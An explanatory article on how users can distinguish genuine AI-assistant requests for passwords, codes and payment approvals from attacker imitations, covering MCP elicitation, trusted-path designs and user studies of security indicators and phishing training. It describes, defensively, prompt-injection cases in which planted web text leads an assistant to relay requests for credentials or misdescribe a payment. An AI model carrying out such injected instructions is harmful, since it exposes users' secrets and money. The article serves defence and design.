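# How users can tell that a request comes from their own AI assistant and not from an attacker

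## How an assistant's requests reach the user and where an attacker can enter

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is an AI system that acts for a user with tools such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment. Some tasks require a secret or a decision that only the user can supply. A *request for a secret* is a message asking the user for something that gives access, such as a password or a one-time code. A *request for a decision* is a message asking the user to approve or refuse an action, such as a payment or the deletion of a file. Criminals have long imitated such messages from banks, websites and operating systems. Assistants now send them too, and an attacker who can imitate or steer the assistant can ask for the same secrets and decisions.

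Most assistants ask for permission in the middle of a task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations during the work. They argue that asking for everything at the start would not work because nobody can list in advance every permission a task will need. New sub-goals turn up, outside conditions change, and the assistant has to replan.

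### A flight booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight and then turns to something else. A few minutes later the assistant asks for the password to the user's airline account, then for the one-time code the airline has just sent to the user's phone, and finally for approval of a 412-euro payment. The first two requests are for secrets, and the third is for a decision.

Products already work roughly like this. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an assistant with its own browser on a remote computer. It can look for flights, and when it reaches a sign-in page, it pauses and shows the user a form for the username and password. The user may also have to enter a security code. The assistant asks for confirmation in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The task keeps running after the user closes the laptop, so any of these requests may arrive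 hours later, on a phone, while the user is thinking about something else.

### Phishing, prompt injection and what they are after

Phishing means obtaining secrets or approvals by posing as someone the victim trusts. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it more narrowly in its rules for digital sign-in, as an impostor fooling a person into presenting a password or other proof of identity to the wrong party. The definition applies however the person reached the impostor, so a link in an email and a doctored search result both count. By the same reasoning, so would a link that an assistant passed on.

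A one-time code is a short number, often six digits, that works once and soon expires. It stops a thief who has only the password, but it does not stop phishing. The code is not tied to the site where the user types it, so an impostor's page collects it and forwards it to the real site while it is still valid. For this reason, NIST does not count any method in which people copy a code by hand as phishing-resistant.

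A passkey closes that gap. It is a signing key on the user's device that works only with the site or app for which the device created it. The software picks the key by the site's verified name, so a look-alike site gets nothing useful even if the user is fooled. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use, and 75% of the 11,000 people in its survey had enabled at least one. Only 49% use them regularly where they can, so assistants will keep encountering password fields for some time.

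Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material the assistant reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, except that the target is an AI rather than a person. The text can be almost anywhere the assistant looks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists malicious sites, third-party content embedded in an otherwise legitimate page, and user reviews.

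According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with real authority that an outsider may be able to misuse. The planted text can be subtler than a crude command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker gives a plausible reason for the request.

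### The path of one request

The model itself often writes the text of a request, using everything in its context, including the user's instruction, the airline's page, the reviews and perhaps an email. Anyone who can put words into that material has some influence over the request.

Some requests come from a tool rather than from the assistant's model. Many assistants connect to outside tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP distinguishes the *host*, the application the user looks at, from the *servers*, the outside programs that provide the tools. Inside the host, a *client* handles the connection to each server. When a server needs something from the user, it answers the client's call with a notice that input is missing and a message explaining why it is needed. *Elicitation* (2026), a chapter of the MCP specification, sets out the rules for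 this exchange. In an example from MCP's guide to clients, a travel server asks the user to confirm a $3,000 holiday in Barcelona and to add seat and room preferences. The server's operator wrote that message, and the model may not have written any of it.

The host application controls everything the user sees on the screen, including the request's frame, labels and buttons, so it can write anything there. The MCP specification requires the host to make clear which server sent the request and to give the user a way to decline, but otherwise leaves the design open. The same question may therefore look quite different in two assistants, and users can't learn to recognise a single standard dialog.

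Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in January that a tool can also return its own interactive panel, such as a form, dashboard or checkout, which appears inside the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are among the applications that support this. Model Context Protocol explains that the host puts the panel in a sandbox, an isolated frame that prevents the panel's code from reaching the contents of the surrounding window. The host can also inspect a panel before showing it and require approval before the panel triggers further actions. These measures protect the application well but protect the user less, because a hostile panel could still display a password box or a convincing copy of the host's approval dialog within its own frame. Panels can also send follow-up messages into the conversation and add to the material the model reads, which gives a tool another way to influence the next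 question.

**The user reads the message.** The message shares a screen with browser tabs, notifications, emails and other programs, all of which can write to the user without involving the assistant. The user can't tell from the pixels alone which program drew them. Operating system designers addressed this problem long ago with the trusted path, a channel to the genuine system that other software can't imitate or read.

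Who can read the user's answer depends on where the user types it. A password typed into the chat goes to the application, the company running it and the model, which may pass it to the next tool it calls. MCP offers two other routes. In *form mode*, the client shows a form and passes the answers to the server, so both have access to them. In *URL mode*, the user opens a web page and types the answer there. The client receives the user's agreement to open the page but no information about what happens afterward.

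The specification forbids servers to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials by form and requires them to use URL mode instead. A dishonest server can ignore this rule, and the user's protection then depends on the client labeling the sender and the user noticing that something is wrong. URL mode also carries a phishing risk, because it sends the user to a web page that may not be the right one. The client must display the site's name and get consent before opening the link, which helps a user who knows what name to expect.

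Several products keep login credentials from the model in other ways. OpenAI's cloud browser sends credentials from its sign-in form straight to the remote browser, and the model cannot see them. In OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the user takes over the virtual browser to log in, and the system captures no screenshots while they do so. In Chrome, the user confirms a sign-in and Google's password manager carries it out, so the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

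An approval carries a different risk when the user sends it back. The "yes" is usually not secret, but the user has to trust that the program receiving it will run the action the message described.

### Three ways a request can go wrong

The path leaves room for three quite different failures, and the flight booking can show each of them.

*Other software imitates the assistant.* While the booking is under way, an attacker uses a web page or text message that looks like the assistant's to ask for the airline's one-time code. The real assistant is not involved and may be working perfectly, so the user's problem is to tell who sent the request.

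*The real assistant passes on an attacker's request.* For example, an attacker plants an instruction in a page of airfares. The assistant reads it and tells the user, in its usual window and tone, that a certain site needs the airline password to hold the price. The message really does come from the assistant, so checking its source won't keep the password from the attacker. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people against compromised assistants and found the participants significantly vulnerable.

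*The real assistant asks, but its description does not match the action.* For example, the message reads "Pay 412 euros to the airline", but the payment goes to another recipient or is for 612 euros. Prompt injection, a software bug or a mistake by the model can cause this, so the user can lose money even without an attacker. Only comparing the message with the action would reveal the mismatch, because the message can be wrong even when it comes from the real assistant and no outsider influenced its wording.

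One attack can combine all three, for instance when planted text changes the payee and then supplies a reassuring description. They should still be considered separately, because a defense against one may not help against the others. A window that nobody could forge would stop imitation but not the other two. Replacing the airline password with a passkey would give the fake page and the planted instruction much less to steal, but it wouldn't ensure that the 412 euros go where the message claims.

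### What changes when an AI stands in the middle

Little of this would surprise a bank's fraud department. But an assistant does alter the user's position in several ways, mostly for the worse.

A conventional password dialog has the same words and layout every time, so an odd phrase may reveal a forgery. An assistant writes each request anew, so the genuine message about the airline password may never have appeared in that form before, and the user has nothing to compare a fake with. Timing is little help either. A login box normally appears because the user has just opened a site, whereas an assistant asks whenever the task needs something.

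An assistant also relays messages from different senders in a single voice. In an inbox, the airline, the hotel and a stranger each appear under their own name. The assistant reads all three and reports them in its own words, so unless it says where each claim came from, the stranger's request seems as credible to the user as the assistant itself.

The change in what the user expects may matter most. Standard advice against phishing is to distrust requests one did not ask for. But someone who has told an assistant to book a flight has in effect invited questions, and will see one about the airline account as a reassuring sign of progress. The assistant may also ask a great many questions. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming job can set off dozens of approval prompts, and they warn of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

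An assistant can run checks that few people do, such as looking up a sender or comparing a link with an airline's real address, and it does not get bored. Before the user sees a sign-in request in OpenAI's cloud browser, an additional model checks the request and the place where the user's information would go for signs of phishing. Chrome scans every page its agent visits for injected instructions, in addition to its ordinary scam detection. A separate model in Chrome vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. That model receives only a summary of the proposed action and no raw web content, so a malicious page cannot address it directly. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that instructions from a website can never authorise ChatGPT to share information or take a sensitive action. The user has to confirm, after reading what will be sent, where and why.

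These checks are useful but incomplete. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards do not eliminate every risk, and Parker concedes that Chrome's scanner cannot flag everything. The checks also cover only what passes through the assistant, so they cannot catch a fake message sent directly to the user's phone.

The better argument for assistants is probably that they can make many requests unnecessary. The cloud browser stays signed in between tasks until the session expires, and a password manager can fill in what the user would otherwise type. A user who almost never gets password requests has more reason to be suspicious when one arrives. For the flight, an existing session with the airline could remove the need for both the password and the code, so the user would only have to decide whether to pay the 412 euros.

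## Trusted path: a channel that other software cannot imitate

Fake password boxes are older than the web. The US Department of Defense (1985) addressed them in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating the security of computers that handle classified information. The standard grew out of work that began in 1967, when a task force started studying how to protect classified data on shared machines. People with different clearances used the same computer, and any of them could have left behind a program that looked like the login screen.

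The standard separates the hardware and software responsible for enforcing the security rules, called the *trusted computing base* or trusted base, from the rest of the system. Only the trusted base has to be correct. In the highest-rated systems, according to the Department of Defense, most components "can be completely untrusted". A *trusted path* lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted base. Only the person or the trusted base can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

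The ratings, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Systems below B2 needed no trusted path. A B2 system had to provide one for login, and only the user could start it. A B3 system had to provide one whenever the user needed to be sure of being connected to the trusted base, for instance to change security level, and the trusted base could also start the exchange. The path also had to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". The trusted path requirements for A1 were the same as for B3.

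The B2 rule is easier for the user. Only the user can start the exchange, so a login box that appears by itself must be fake, however convincing it looks. If the system can also start the exchange, the user has to judge an unexpected message by its appearance. This is usually the case with assistants, because they interrupt the user with requests.

The B3 wording guarantees both identity (the user knows what they are talking to) and secrecy (nothing else reads what they type). A system can provide one without the other. A program that records keystrokes can steal a password typed into the genuine login box, and a fake box can steal one on a machine where no program can record keystrokes. The sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser provides some secrecy, since the model can't see what the user enters, but the user still has to work out whether the form is genuine.

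### The secure attention key

The best-known trusted path is Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows. Security engineers call such a key combination a secure attention key or secure attention sequence. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* explains how it works. Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles sign-in, registers the combination at startup, before any other application can claim it. It then creates three *desktops*, or separate surfaces for windows. Only one is visible at a time. The user's programs run on one, the screen saver runs on another, and Winlogon keeps the third for sign-in and other secure dialogs. When the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, Winlogon switches the screen to its own desktop.

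Suppose a malicious program displays a perfect copy of the sign-in box and waits for a password. When the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Del, the program can't intercept the keys, and the screen switches to Winlogon's desktop, where the copy isn't visible. This protects the user even if the copy looks identical to the real box, whereas most defenses against imitation rely on people spotting a difference.

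However, it doesn't protect a user who doesn't press the keys. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes how the fake box captures the password and the attacker then signs in with all the victim's rights. Typing text into a window is normal, so Windows doesn't block it. The user therefore has to know that a genuine sign-in starts with the keys, and be suspicious of any box that appears without them.

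Many users have no chance to learn this. Microsoft's page lists the key press as required by default on client computers, but CloudInfra's *Enable/Disable CTRL+ALT+DEL Key Logon using Intune* reproduces the policy's own explanatory text, which contradicts that. According to the text, stand-alone computers do not require the keys by default, and neither do computers on a company network from Windows 8 onwards. This fits the ordinary home PC, which goes straight to the sign-in box, so a box that appears without the key press looks normal there.

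There was a decent reason to make the keys optional, since some people with physical impairments can't press three at once. The idea also works without a keyboard. On a tablet, Microsoft uses hardware buttons instead, such as power and volume-down together.

Windows also has a policy that requires a trusted path every time a user enters credentials, not only at sign-in. Microsoft's *Asking for clear written documentation that "Require trusted path for credential entry" is no longer recommended* (2019) responds to a customer who wanted written notice that the company had withdrawn its recommendation of this policy. Microsoft had never recommended it, and one of the company's security specialists had publicly demonstrated how useless it was. Making users press a special key before each of an assistant's dozens of questions would probably work no better, so a trusted path is best kept for the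 few requests that could do real harm.

### Screens, borders and buttons

Three later designs deal with requests outside the login screen. Windows shows some permission prompts on a *secure desktop*. Qubes OS, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines called *qubes*, draws a coloured border around each window. Users confirm payments on Apple devices by double-pressing a button wired to the Secure Enclave, a protected component separate from the main processor.

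| Design | Who can draw the sign | Who starts the exchange | What it proves | If the sign is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+Alt+Del | Winlogon, on its own desktop | The user | The sign-in screen belongs to Windows | A fake box can take the password |
| Windows secure desktop | Trusted Windows processes | A program that wants administrator rights | Windows is showing the prompt | The user has to notice its absence |
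| Qubes OS border | The trusted window manager | Nobody, as the border is always there | Which qube owns the window | The window may pass for part of the trusted system |
| Apple double press | The device's interface draws the prompt | The interface, and the user answers | To the device, that a person pressed the button | The device has no confirmation to act on |

When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows dims the ordinary desktop and shows the prompt on the secure desktop, which only Windows processes can access, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. Without this separation, malware could interfere with a genuine prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* gives the example of a program that hides the real mouse pointer and draws a false one some distance away, so that the user clicks "Allow" while seeming to point at something else.

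The secure desktop protects the genuine prompt very well, but it can't stop a program from drawing a fake one on the ordinary desktop and asking for a password there. The defense then depends on users noticing the fake. Tenable's *2.3.17.7 Ensure 'User Account Control'*, an entry in a security checklist, says that people who are used to the dimmed screen are more likely to notice when a prompt appears without it. A fake could also imitate the dimming. The next section describes tests of how people respond to faked operating-system password windows.

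Qubes OS always shows the sign. A user might keep banking in one qube and general browsing in another, each with its own border colour. The window manager that draws the borders runs outside all the qubes, and according to Qubes OS, programs inside the qubes "cannot fake" the borders. The title bar also begins with the qube's name. The system also keeps typed input secret. According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, keystrokes go only to the qube whose window is active, and no qube can read what the user types into another.

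A border helps only while the system controls the whole screen. Qubes OS's *How to enter fullscreen mode* explains that a qube filling the screen could appear to leave full-screen mode while drawing an imitation of the entire desktop, borders included. The system therefore refuses full-screen requests from qubes by default. Users who allow them can't rely on borders alone, but they can check by pressing a key combination that no qube can intercept, such as Alt+Tab, which shows the real list of windows.

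*Qubes Security Bulletin 072* (2021) reports a bug in how Qubes OS drew window borders. Two components shared the job, and a mismatch over which one was responsible for a window could leave it with no border. A malicious qube could then paint a border in a more trusted colour just inside the window's edge and ask for a passphrase. It could also leave the border off, which could suggest the highest level of trust because the trusted system's own windows normally have no coloured border. Interface designers could easily repeat this mistake if they label messages from outside tools and leave the assistant's own messages plain.

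Apple's double press works in the opposite direction, by confirming to the device that a person responded. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from the button to the Enclave, designed so that even software running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can't fake a press. Devices with a fingerprint reader use a scan for the same purpose. The press doesn't show the person who drew the prompt or whether the amount on it is right. It is still valuable, because malware that has taken over the operating system can't approve a payment without getting a person to press the button.

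### Four months with a protected password box

Building a trusted path does not ensure that ordinary people can use it correctly week after week. *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* (Libonati, McCune and Reiter, presented at the NDSS computer security conference) reports a test of this with Bumpy, a system for typing a password on a computer that malware may control completely.

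Bumpy, a system for protecting typed passwords, has a small module that is isolated from the operating system by hardware and receives every keystroke before other software does. The user types "@@" before a password. The module encrypts the password for the website and passes only asterisks to the rest of the computer. A separate device, the trusted monitor, beeps and shows the address and logo of the site that will receive the password. The user is supposed to check the address and logo before typing the password.

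Libonati and colleagues compared the original design with three variants. In the first, the user double-clicked the password field instead of typing "@@". The second dropped the monitor and gave each site its own prefix, such as "@ama@" for Amazon. In the third, the monitor displayed two random digits that users had to type before the password, which forced them to look at the monitor.

The 85 participants were students on a general university course, and only one was majoring in computer science. For 107 days, they logged in to the course web page using either their assigned design or an ordinary password box. They had guidance for the first 15 days but not for the next 28. Over the next 26 days, about half of the login pages included a simulated active attack. For the final 38 days, students also received a warning whenever they had exposed part of their password. Each student could win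 up to $150, but the amount fell if they leaked password characters.

The active attacks changed something the user could see. The monitor might fail to respond or show the wrong site, or the prefix might already be in the password field. At other logins the simulated malware only listened, so a password could be captured only if the user forgot to turn the protection on.

| Design | Average login time | Share of password leaked to listening malware | Leaked in active attacks, before warnings | Leaked in active attacks, after warnings |
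|---|---|---|---|---|
| "@@" and monitor | 9.2 seconds | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Double-click and monitor | 8.6 seconds | 3% | 41% | 18% |
| Prefix for each site, no monitor | 6.3 seconds | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| "@@", monitor and copied digits | 11.5 seconds | 6% | 25% | 4% |

An ordinary password box took 4.4 seconds and would have given listening malware the whole password every time. Compared with this, all four designs did well. The students learned to use an attention sequence and kept using it for months, and they logged in successfully about as often as the control group.

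The students were much worse at noticing when the procedure changed. In the wrong-site attack, the monitor showed the address and logo of Duke University, a sports rival of their own university. Before the warnings began, students who had to copy digits from the monitor leaked 43% of their password on average. They had to look at the display to log in, but many evidently copied the digits without noticing the name beside them. Warnings reduced the average to 7%.

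Libonati and colleagues conclude that signs users must act on protect them better than signs they are only asked to notice. The evidence for this is limited, and some comparisons involved very few students. Against active attacks, the design that had users copy digits did no better than the original design until the warnings began, and the later difference between the two was not statistically significant. Only the design without a monitor clearly did worse. Its users often typed straight into a field where the malware had already put their prefix.

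The setting was also unrealistic in ways that could have biased the results in either direction. The monitor was a small window on the same web page instead of a separate device, which may have made it easier to ignore. But unlike people at home, the students had a financial reason to be careful, a briefing about malware, and a reminder that they could reload a suspicious page.

### What could vouch for an assistant

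An assistant's model can't be part of the trusted base. For a B3 rating, the base had to use a simple mechanism with precisely defined behaviour and exclude anything security didn't require. A language model isn't simple, and its behaviour isn't precisely defined. More importantly, prompt injection can put an attacker's request into the model's messages even when the model runs exactly as its developer built it.

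Definitions of the trusted base vary. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model's weights and system prompt, even though it calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output other components must validate. These positions are compatible because the survey's trusted base includes any component whose compromise would undermine security. Someone who alters the weights can undermine security, so developers have to protect them, but that protection doesn't make what the model writes reliable evidence of who is asking.

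The trusted path also has to keep the assistant out. An assistant that can see the screen and control the mouse could read a password as the user types it, or click "Allow" on its own request. The Windows secure desktop prevents malware from doing these same things. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving agents their own account and desktop, with limited access to what the user is doing. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the same goal of letting agents work without the full authority of the user's session.

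The operating system is the natural candidate for the trusted base. TechSpective's *Windows becoming operating system for AI agents* (2025) describes one step in this direction. When an agent tries to use a connector (a link to an outside tool or data), Windows prompts the user to allow it once, always or never. The article adds that such prompts must not become something users ignore, as cookie banners have.

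The *application shell*, the fixed code of the host application, could also belong to the trusted base. It can report truthfully which tool sent a request because it received the request. But any other program may draw a copy of its window, so the shell needs support from the operating system or the hardware to prove that the window on the screen is its own.

**In a chat window**, the model or a tool's panel may have produced anything inside the conversation, so an "Approve" button there doesn't prove that a request is genuine. The shell would have to reserve an area that neither the model nor the panel can draw on or cover, and show sensitive requests only there. The Qubes bulletin is a warning about covering, because it also describes embedded windows that could cover the border of the window containing them.

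A safer arrangement would follow the old B2 rule and let the user start the exchange. The assistant would say only that a request was waiting, and the user would open the list of pending requests with a key or button that the operating system handles. If the message was fake, the list would be empty. The Bumpy results suggest that people could learn this habit, but it is less certain that they would resist a message telling them to skip it. For a chat on a website, the shell is a web page that any site can copy, so the address bar is the only sign the page does not control.

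**In a terminal**, the plain-text window in which many programmers run assistants, the problem is worse. Any program running there can print any characters in any colour anywhere in the text area, including an exact copy of the assistant's approval question. The shell can filter its tools' output to prevent it from redrawing the screen, but a program that the assistant has started may be able to write to the terminal directly and ask for a password. A terminal assistant should therefore make sensitive requests in a window that the operating system draws.

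**A browser sidebar** has a better starting point, because the browser draws it outside the area where web pages can write. The browser, rather than the model, can also make some of the decisions about when to ask the user. SecurityWeek reports that in Chrome, fixed rules and model-based checks together trigger a confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a stored password, pays, or sends a message. Google also uses a fixed rule to limit model-generated web addresses to known public ones. People can inspect such rules more directly than they can inspect a model. Imitation is again the weak point, because a page can draw a fake sidebar inside its own area, or a whole fake browser if it fills the screen.

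**A screenless speaker** identifies itself only by voice, which a recording or another device in the room can imitate, and anyone within earshot can hear the user's answer. A light and a button wired to a protected chip, similar to Apple's link, could help. The light could show that the speaker's own system is asking, and a press of the button would show that somebody in the room agreed. But neither could show the details of a payment, and other people could still hear a spoken password, so requests that involve either are better moved to a phone.

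Even a perfect trusted path proves only which program a request comes from. Windows will show a genuine prompt on its secure desktop when a malicious program requests administrator rights, and a Qubes border keeps its colour after an attacker has taken over a program inside the qube. In the flight booking, the planted request for the airline password would arrive through the genuine window, with the right border and after the right key press. The path also cannot show that the 412-euro payment matches its description. Trusted rendering is meant to do that by having code outside the assistant's control draw the approval screen from the action itself.

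## What experiments show about spotting a fake request

The Windows secure desktop and the Qubes border both depend on users noticing when a familiar sign is missing, and the students who tested Bumpy were poor at that. Padlocks, chosen pictures and dimmed screens are *security indicators*, visible signs meant to show that a screen is genuine. An attacker who can't copy an indicator will leave it out, so it protects people only if they stop when it is missing. For about two decades, researchers have tested whether people do stop, mostly with bank websites and faked password windows.

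### Missing padlocks and pictures

In the 2000s several American banks had each customer choose a picture, which the bank then showed above the password box at every login. The operator of a fake site would not normally know which picture to show. But an attacker who sits between the customer and the bank can capture the picture and display it, so Bank of America overstated the protection when it told customers that if they recognised their picture they would "know for sure" they had reached the real site.

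*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested the pictures on 67 customers of one such bank. Each person sat alone with a laptop in a Harvard classroom and did five short banking tasks, such as looking up an account balance. Software on the laptop changed what they saw while keeping the real connection secure. At the third task, it removed the padlock and the "https" in the address bar, the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. At the fourth, it replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the picture feature, with "maintenance" misspelled. At the fifth, they saw a full-page browser warning against continuing.

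Of the 67 participants, 28 used their own bank accounts, 19 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 played the same doctor but were given an extra paragraph about wanting to keep the password safe. The table gives the number who typed their password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| What changed | Own account | Playing a role | Playing a role, told to care about security |
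|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Picture replaced by a notice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |

Every participant continued after the padlock disappeared, and none mentioned its absence when asked about difficulties with the task. The warning page stopped most of the people who were using their own accounts. A warning probably does stop people where a missing sign doesn't, but this experiment can't establish that because everyone saw the changes in the same order, with the warning after two other oddities.

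The role-players typed their passwords more readily than people with their own accounts at stake, and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two role-playing groups. This matters for most of the research below, because ethics boards rarely let researchers put real money at risk. The own-account results are more reliable, but eight people are missing from them. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five said they couldn't remember their login details, which may have been a polite way of refusing. Even if all eight would have withheld their passwords when the picture vanished, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have typed theirs.

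For *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer ran a test outside the classroom. In 2013 they recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, supposedly to try out the deposit feature of a new bank website. The account held the participants' pay. Most of them logged in five times over at least five days, and each time the page told them not to enter their password if they didn't recognise their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture. Of the 482 people who finished, 352 (73%) still entered their password.

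Lee and Bauer also tried eleven variations on the ordinary picture. These are the most informative:

| Version | Typed the password without the picture |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 75% |
| Picture with nine times the area | 87% |
| Blinking picture | 57% |
| Picture the user had to click | 74% |
| Picture containing a word the user had to copy | 64% |
| User's own picture, blinking, which the user had to click | 74% |
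| Ordinary picture, double pay | 78% |
| Ordinary picture, notice of recent attacks on banks | 68% |
| Ordinary picture, two logins instead of five | 68% |

Only the blinking picture differed significantly from the ordinary one, and Lee and Bauer recommend blinking as an easy improvement. That seems optimistic, because eleven comparisons gave a roughly 40% chance that at least one would pass their threshold by luck, and the version that combined blinking with two other features did no better than the ordinary picture. The results also give little support to the idea Libonati and colleagues took from Bumpy, that people are safer when they have to act on a sign. Lee and Bauer suspect that some people clicked the maintenance image without looking at it, and that others were glad to skip the copying.

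Lee and Bauer describe a contrary result from a study by Herzberg and Margulies, in which about 60% of users detected a fake login page that lacked their clickable picture. Those users were taking computer science courses, had been told to look out for attacks, and earned bonus points for catching them. The researchers also excluded the 26% who had made no effort to detect attacks. So 60% is perhaps the detection rate a security indicator can achieve with knowledgeable users who are trying hard.

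### Not noticing, or believing the excuse

The usual explanation for these results is that people react to what is on the screen and seldom notice what is missing. *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 Chrome users by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, supports this. The survey showed users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop and asked how they judged its trustworthiness. When the padlock was there, 44% mentioned it, but when it was missing, only about a quarter mentioned its absence. The survey had just asked them to think about security, so people who are simply shopping would presumably notice a missing padlock even less often.

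When the address bar had no padlock icon, 17% of the few respondents who mentioned its absence said they would probably go on with the order, against 61% of those who didn't mention it. Even when present, the padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, which can also be true of a phishing site, but 89% of respondents expected it to mean more than that or something else. One participant in Schechter and colleagues' experiment took similar false comfort from seeing his picture after the browser's warning, and so ignored the warning.

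However, inattention is probably only part of the explanation. In both picture experiments, a notice replaced the picture and gave a reason for the change. Some people may have missed the notice, while others read it and believed it. Lee and Bauer received numerous emails asking whether to log in while the picture was under maintenance, so plenty of people had noticed the change. Only the padlock was removed without a notice in its place, and nobody stopped when it disappeared.

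A bigger badge might help users who didn't look for one, but it does nothing for users who noticed it was missing and accepted that the badge service was down. An assistant's designer should worry about both failures, since they call for different remedies.

### A password window drawn by a web page

Operating-system prompts are closer to an assistant's requests than bank logins are, because they interrupt someone who is busy with another task. For *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid 504 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each in 2012 to review three online games. The first two games were real. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which showed a notice that the game needed extra software from Microsoft or Apple. The site then displayed a copy of the Windows or Mac OS password prompt inside the web page.

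The researchers could not ethically collect the passwords, so they asked people afterwards whether they had typed a real one. They asked anyone who said no for permission to analyze the password they had typed, which made admitting the truth the safest choice for anyone who had lied. Almost one in five people, 95 in total, admitted to typing their real password.

The fake Windows administrator prompts were the most effective, with 57 of 192 people (30%) entering their genuine passwords. In a follow-up with 199 new participants, 41 (21%) entered genuine passwords into one version of that fake prompt. Only 4 of 92 people did so with one of the fake Mac prompts, but the researchers had put more work into the Windows fakes, so the difference is weak evidence of which system is safer.

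The genuine prompt dimmed the screen, but the fake one dimmed nothing, because the researchers thought that dimming only the web page would look more suspicious. Nearly a third of the people who saw the fake prompt still gave up their passwords, which weakens the hope that users accustomed to dimming will notice when it is missing.

About half of the people who refused did so for reasons other than spotting the fake. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the share of refusers who suspected theft at 35.3% in their introduction but at 48.6% (173 of 356) in their results. The higher figure is probably right, since the lower one is close to what one gets by dividing by all 504 participants. More of the refusers (58.7%) worried that the software might harm their computer or steal information, and half said they didn't know which password to enter. One wrote, "If I had known the password, I probably would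 have entered it".

Participants who became suspicious often noticed flaws such as an empty username box, an off-centre window or a missing cancel button. A more careful attacker could fix most of these, but two other checks would have worked even against a perfect copy. One Mac user opened Exposé, a feature that lays out all the open windows, and saw that the password box existed only inside the browser. Pressing Alt+Tab in Qubes OS works the same way. Others knew that their own computer never asked for a password at this point, so they could tell the request was wrong regardless of how it looked.

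Recruiting participants on Mechanical Turk has drawbacks. The workers were young (28 on average), a third were students, and a few guessed that the window was part of the study. Some may have clicked through quickly to get paid. But the setup was more realistic than having people play a doctor in a classroom, because the workers were at their own computers with their own passwords, and the researchers had told them that the game sites were outside the university's control.

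### Training

Employers usually respond to such findings by training their staff. Many send simulated phishing emails with links that lead to a page of advice.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) evaluated phishing training with over 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups, and everyone received one simulated attack a month for eight months. In one group, employees who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they got either a page to read or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one adapted to the email that had fooled them.

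On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. With so many people the difference was statistically significant, but the wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to how many clicked on the vacation message. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven attacks and fell for the eighth. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that people who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course did better.

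One reason is that few people read the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one but didn't finish. It is hard to know how much the exercise contributed, because people who finish optional training may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise explains at least some of the difference, because finishing the static page brought no such benefit.

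An earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was more discouraging. They showed a training page to half of the employees who fell for a simulated attack at a large company. More of the people who clicked on two or more phishing emails were in the training group (801) than outside it (647). *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study at a partner company, found that training helped, but Lain and colleagues attribute this to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, not to the lesson, which few people read. They regard phishing as a problem of attention more than of knowledge.

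That would fit a smaller experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher, which *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews. They gave 355 students and university staff either mindfulness training, rules for recognising phishing, or no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely than the other two groups to fall for a simulated request for university credentials. However, they ran only one test, and ten days is a short follow-up.

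All of these trials measure how often people take the first step, which is not quite the same as how often they hand over a secret. At the hospital, for example, a "failure" was a click on a link, and some of the people who clicked would have stopped at a password box.

### Getting used to the question

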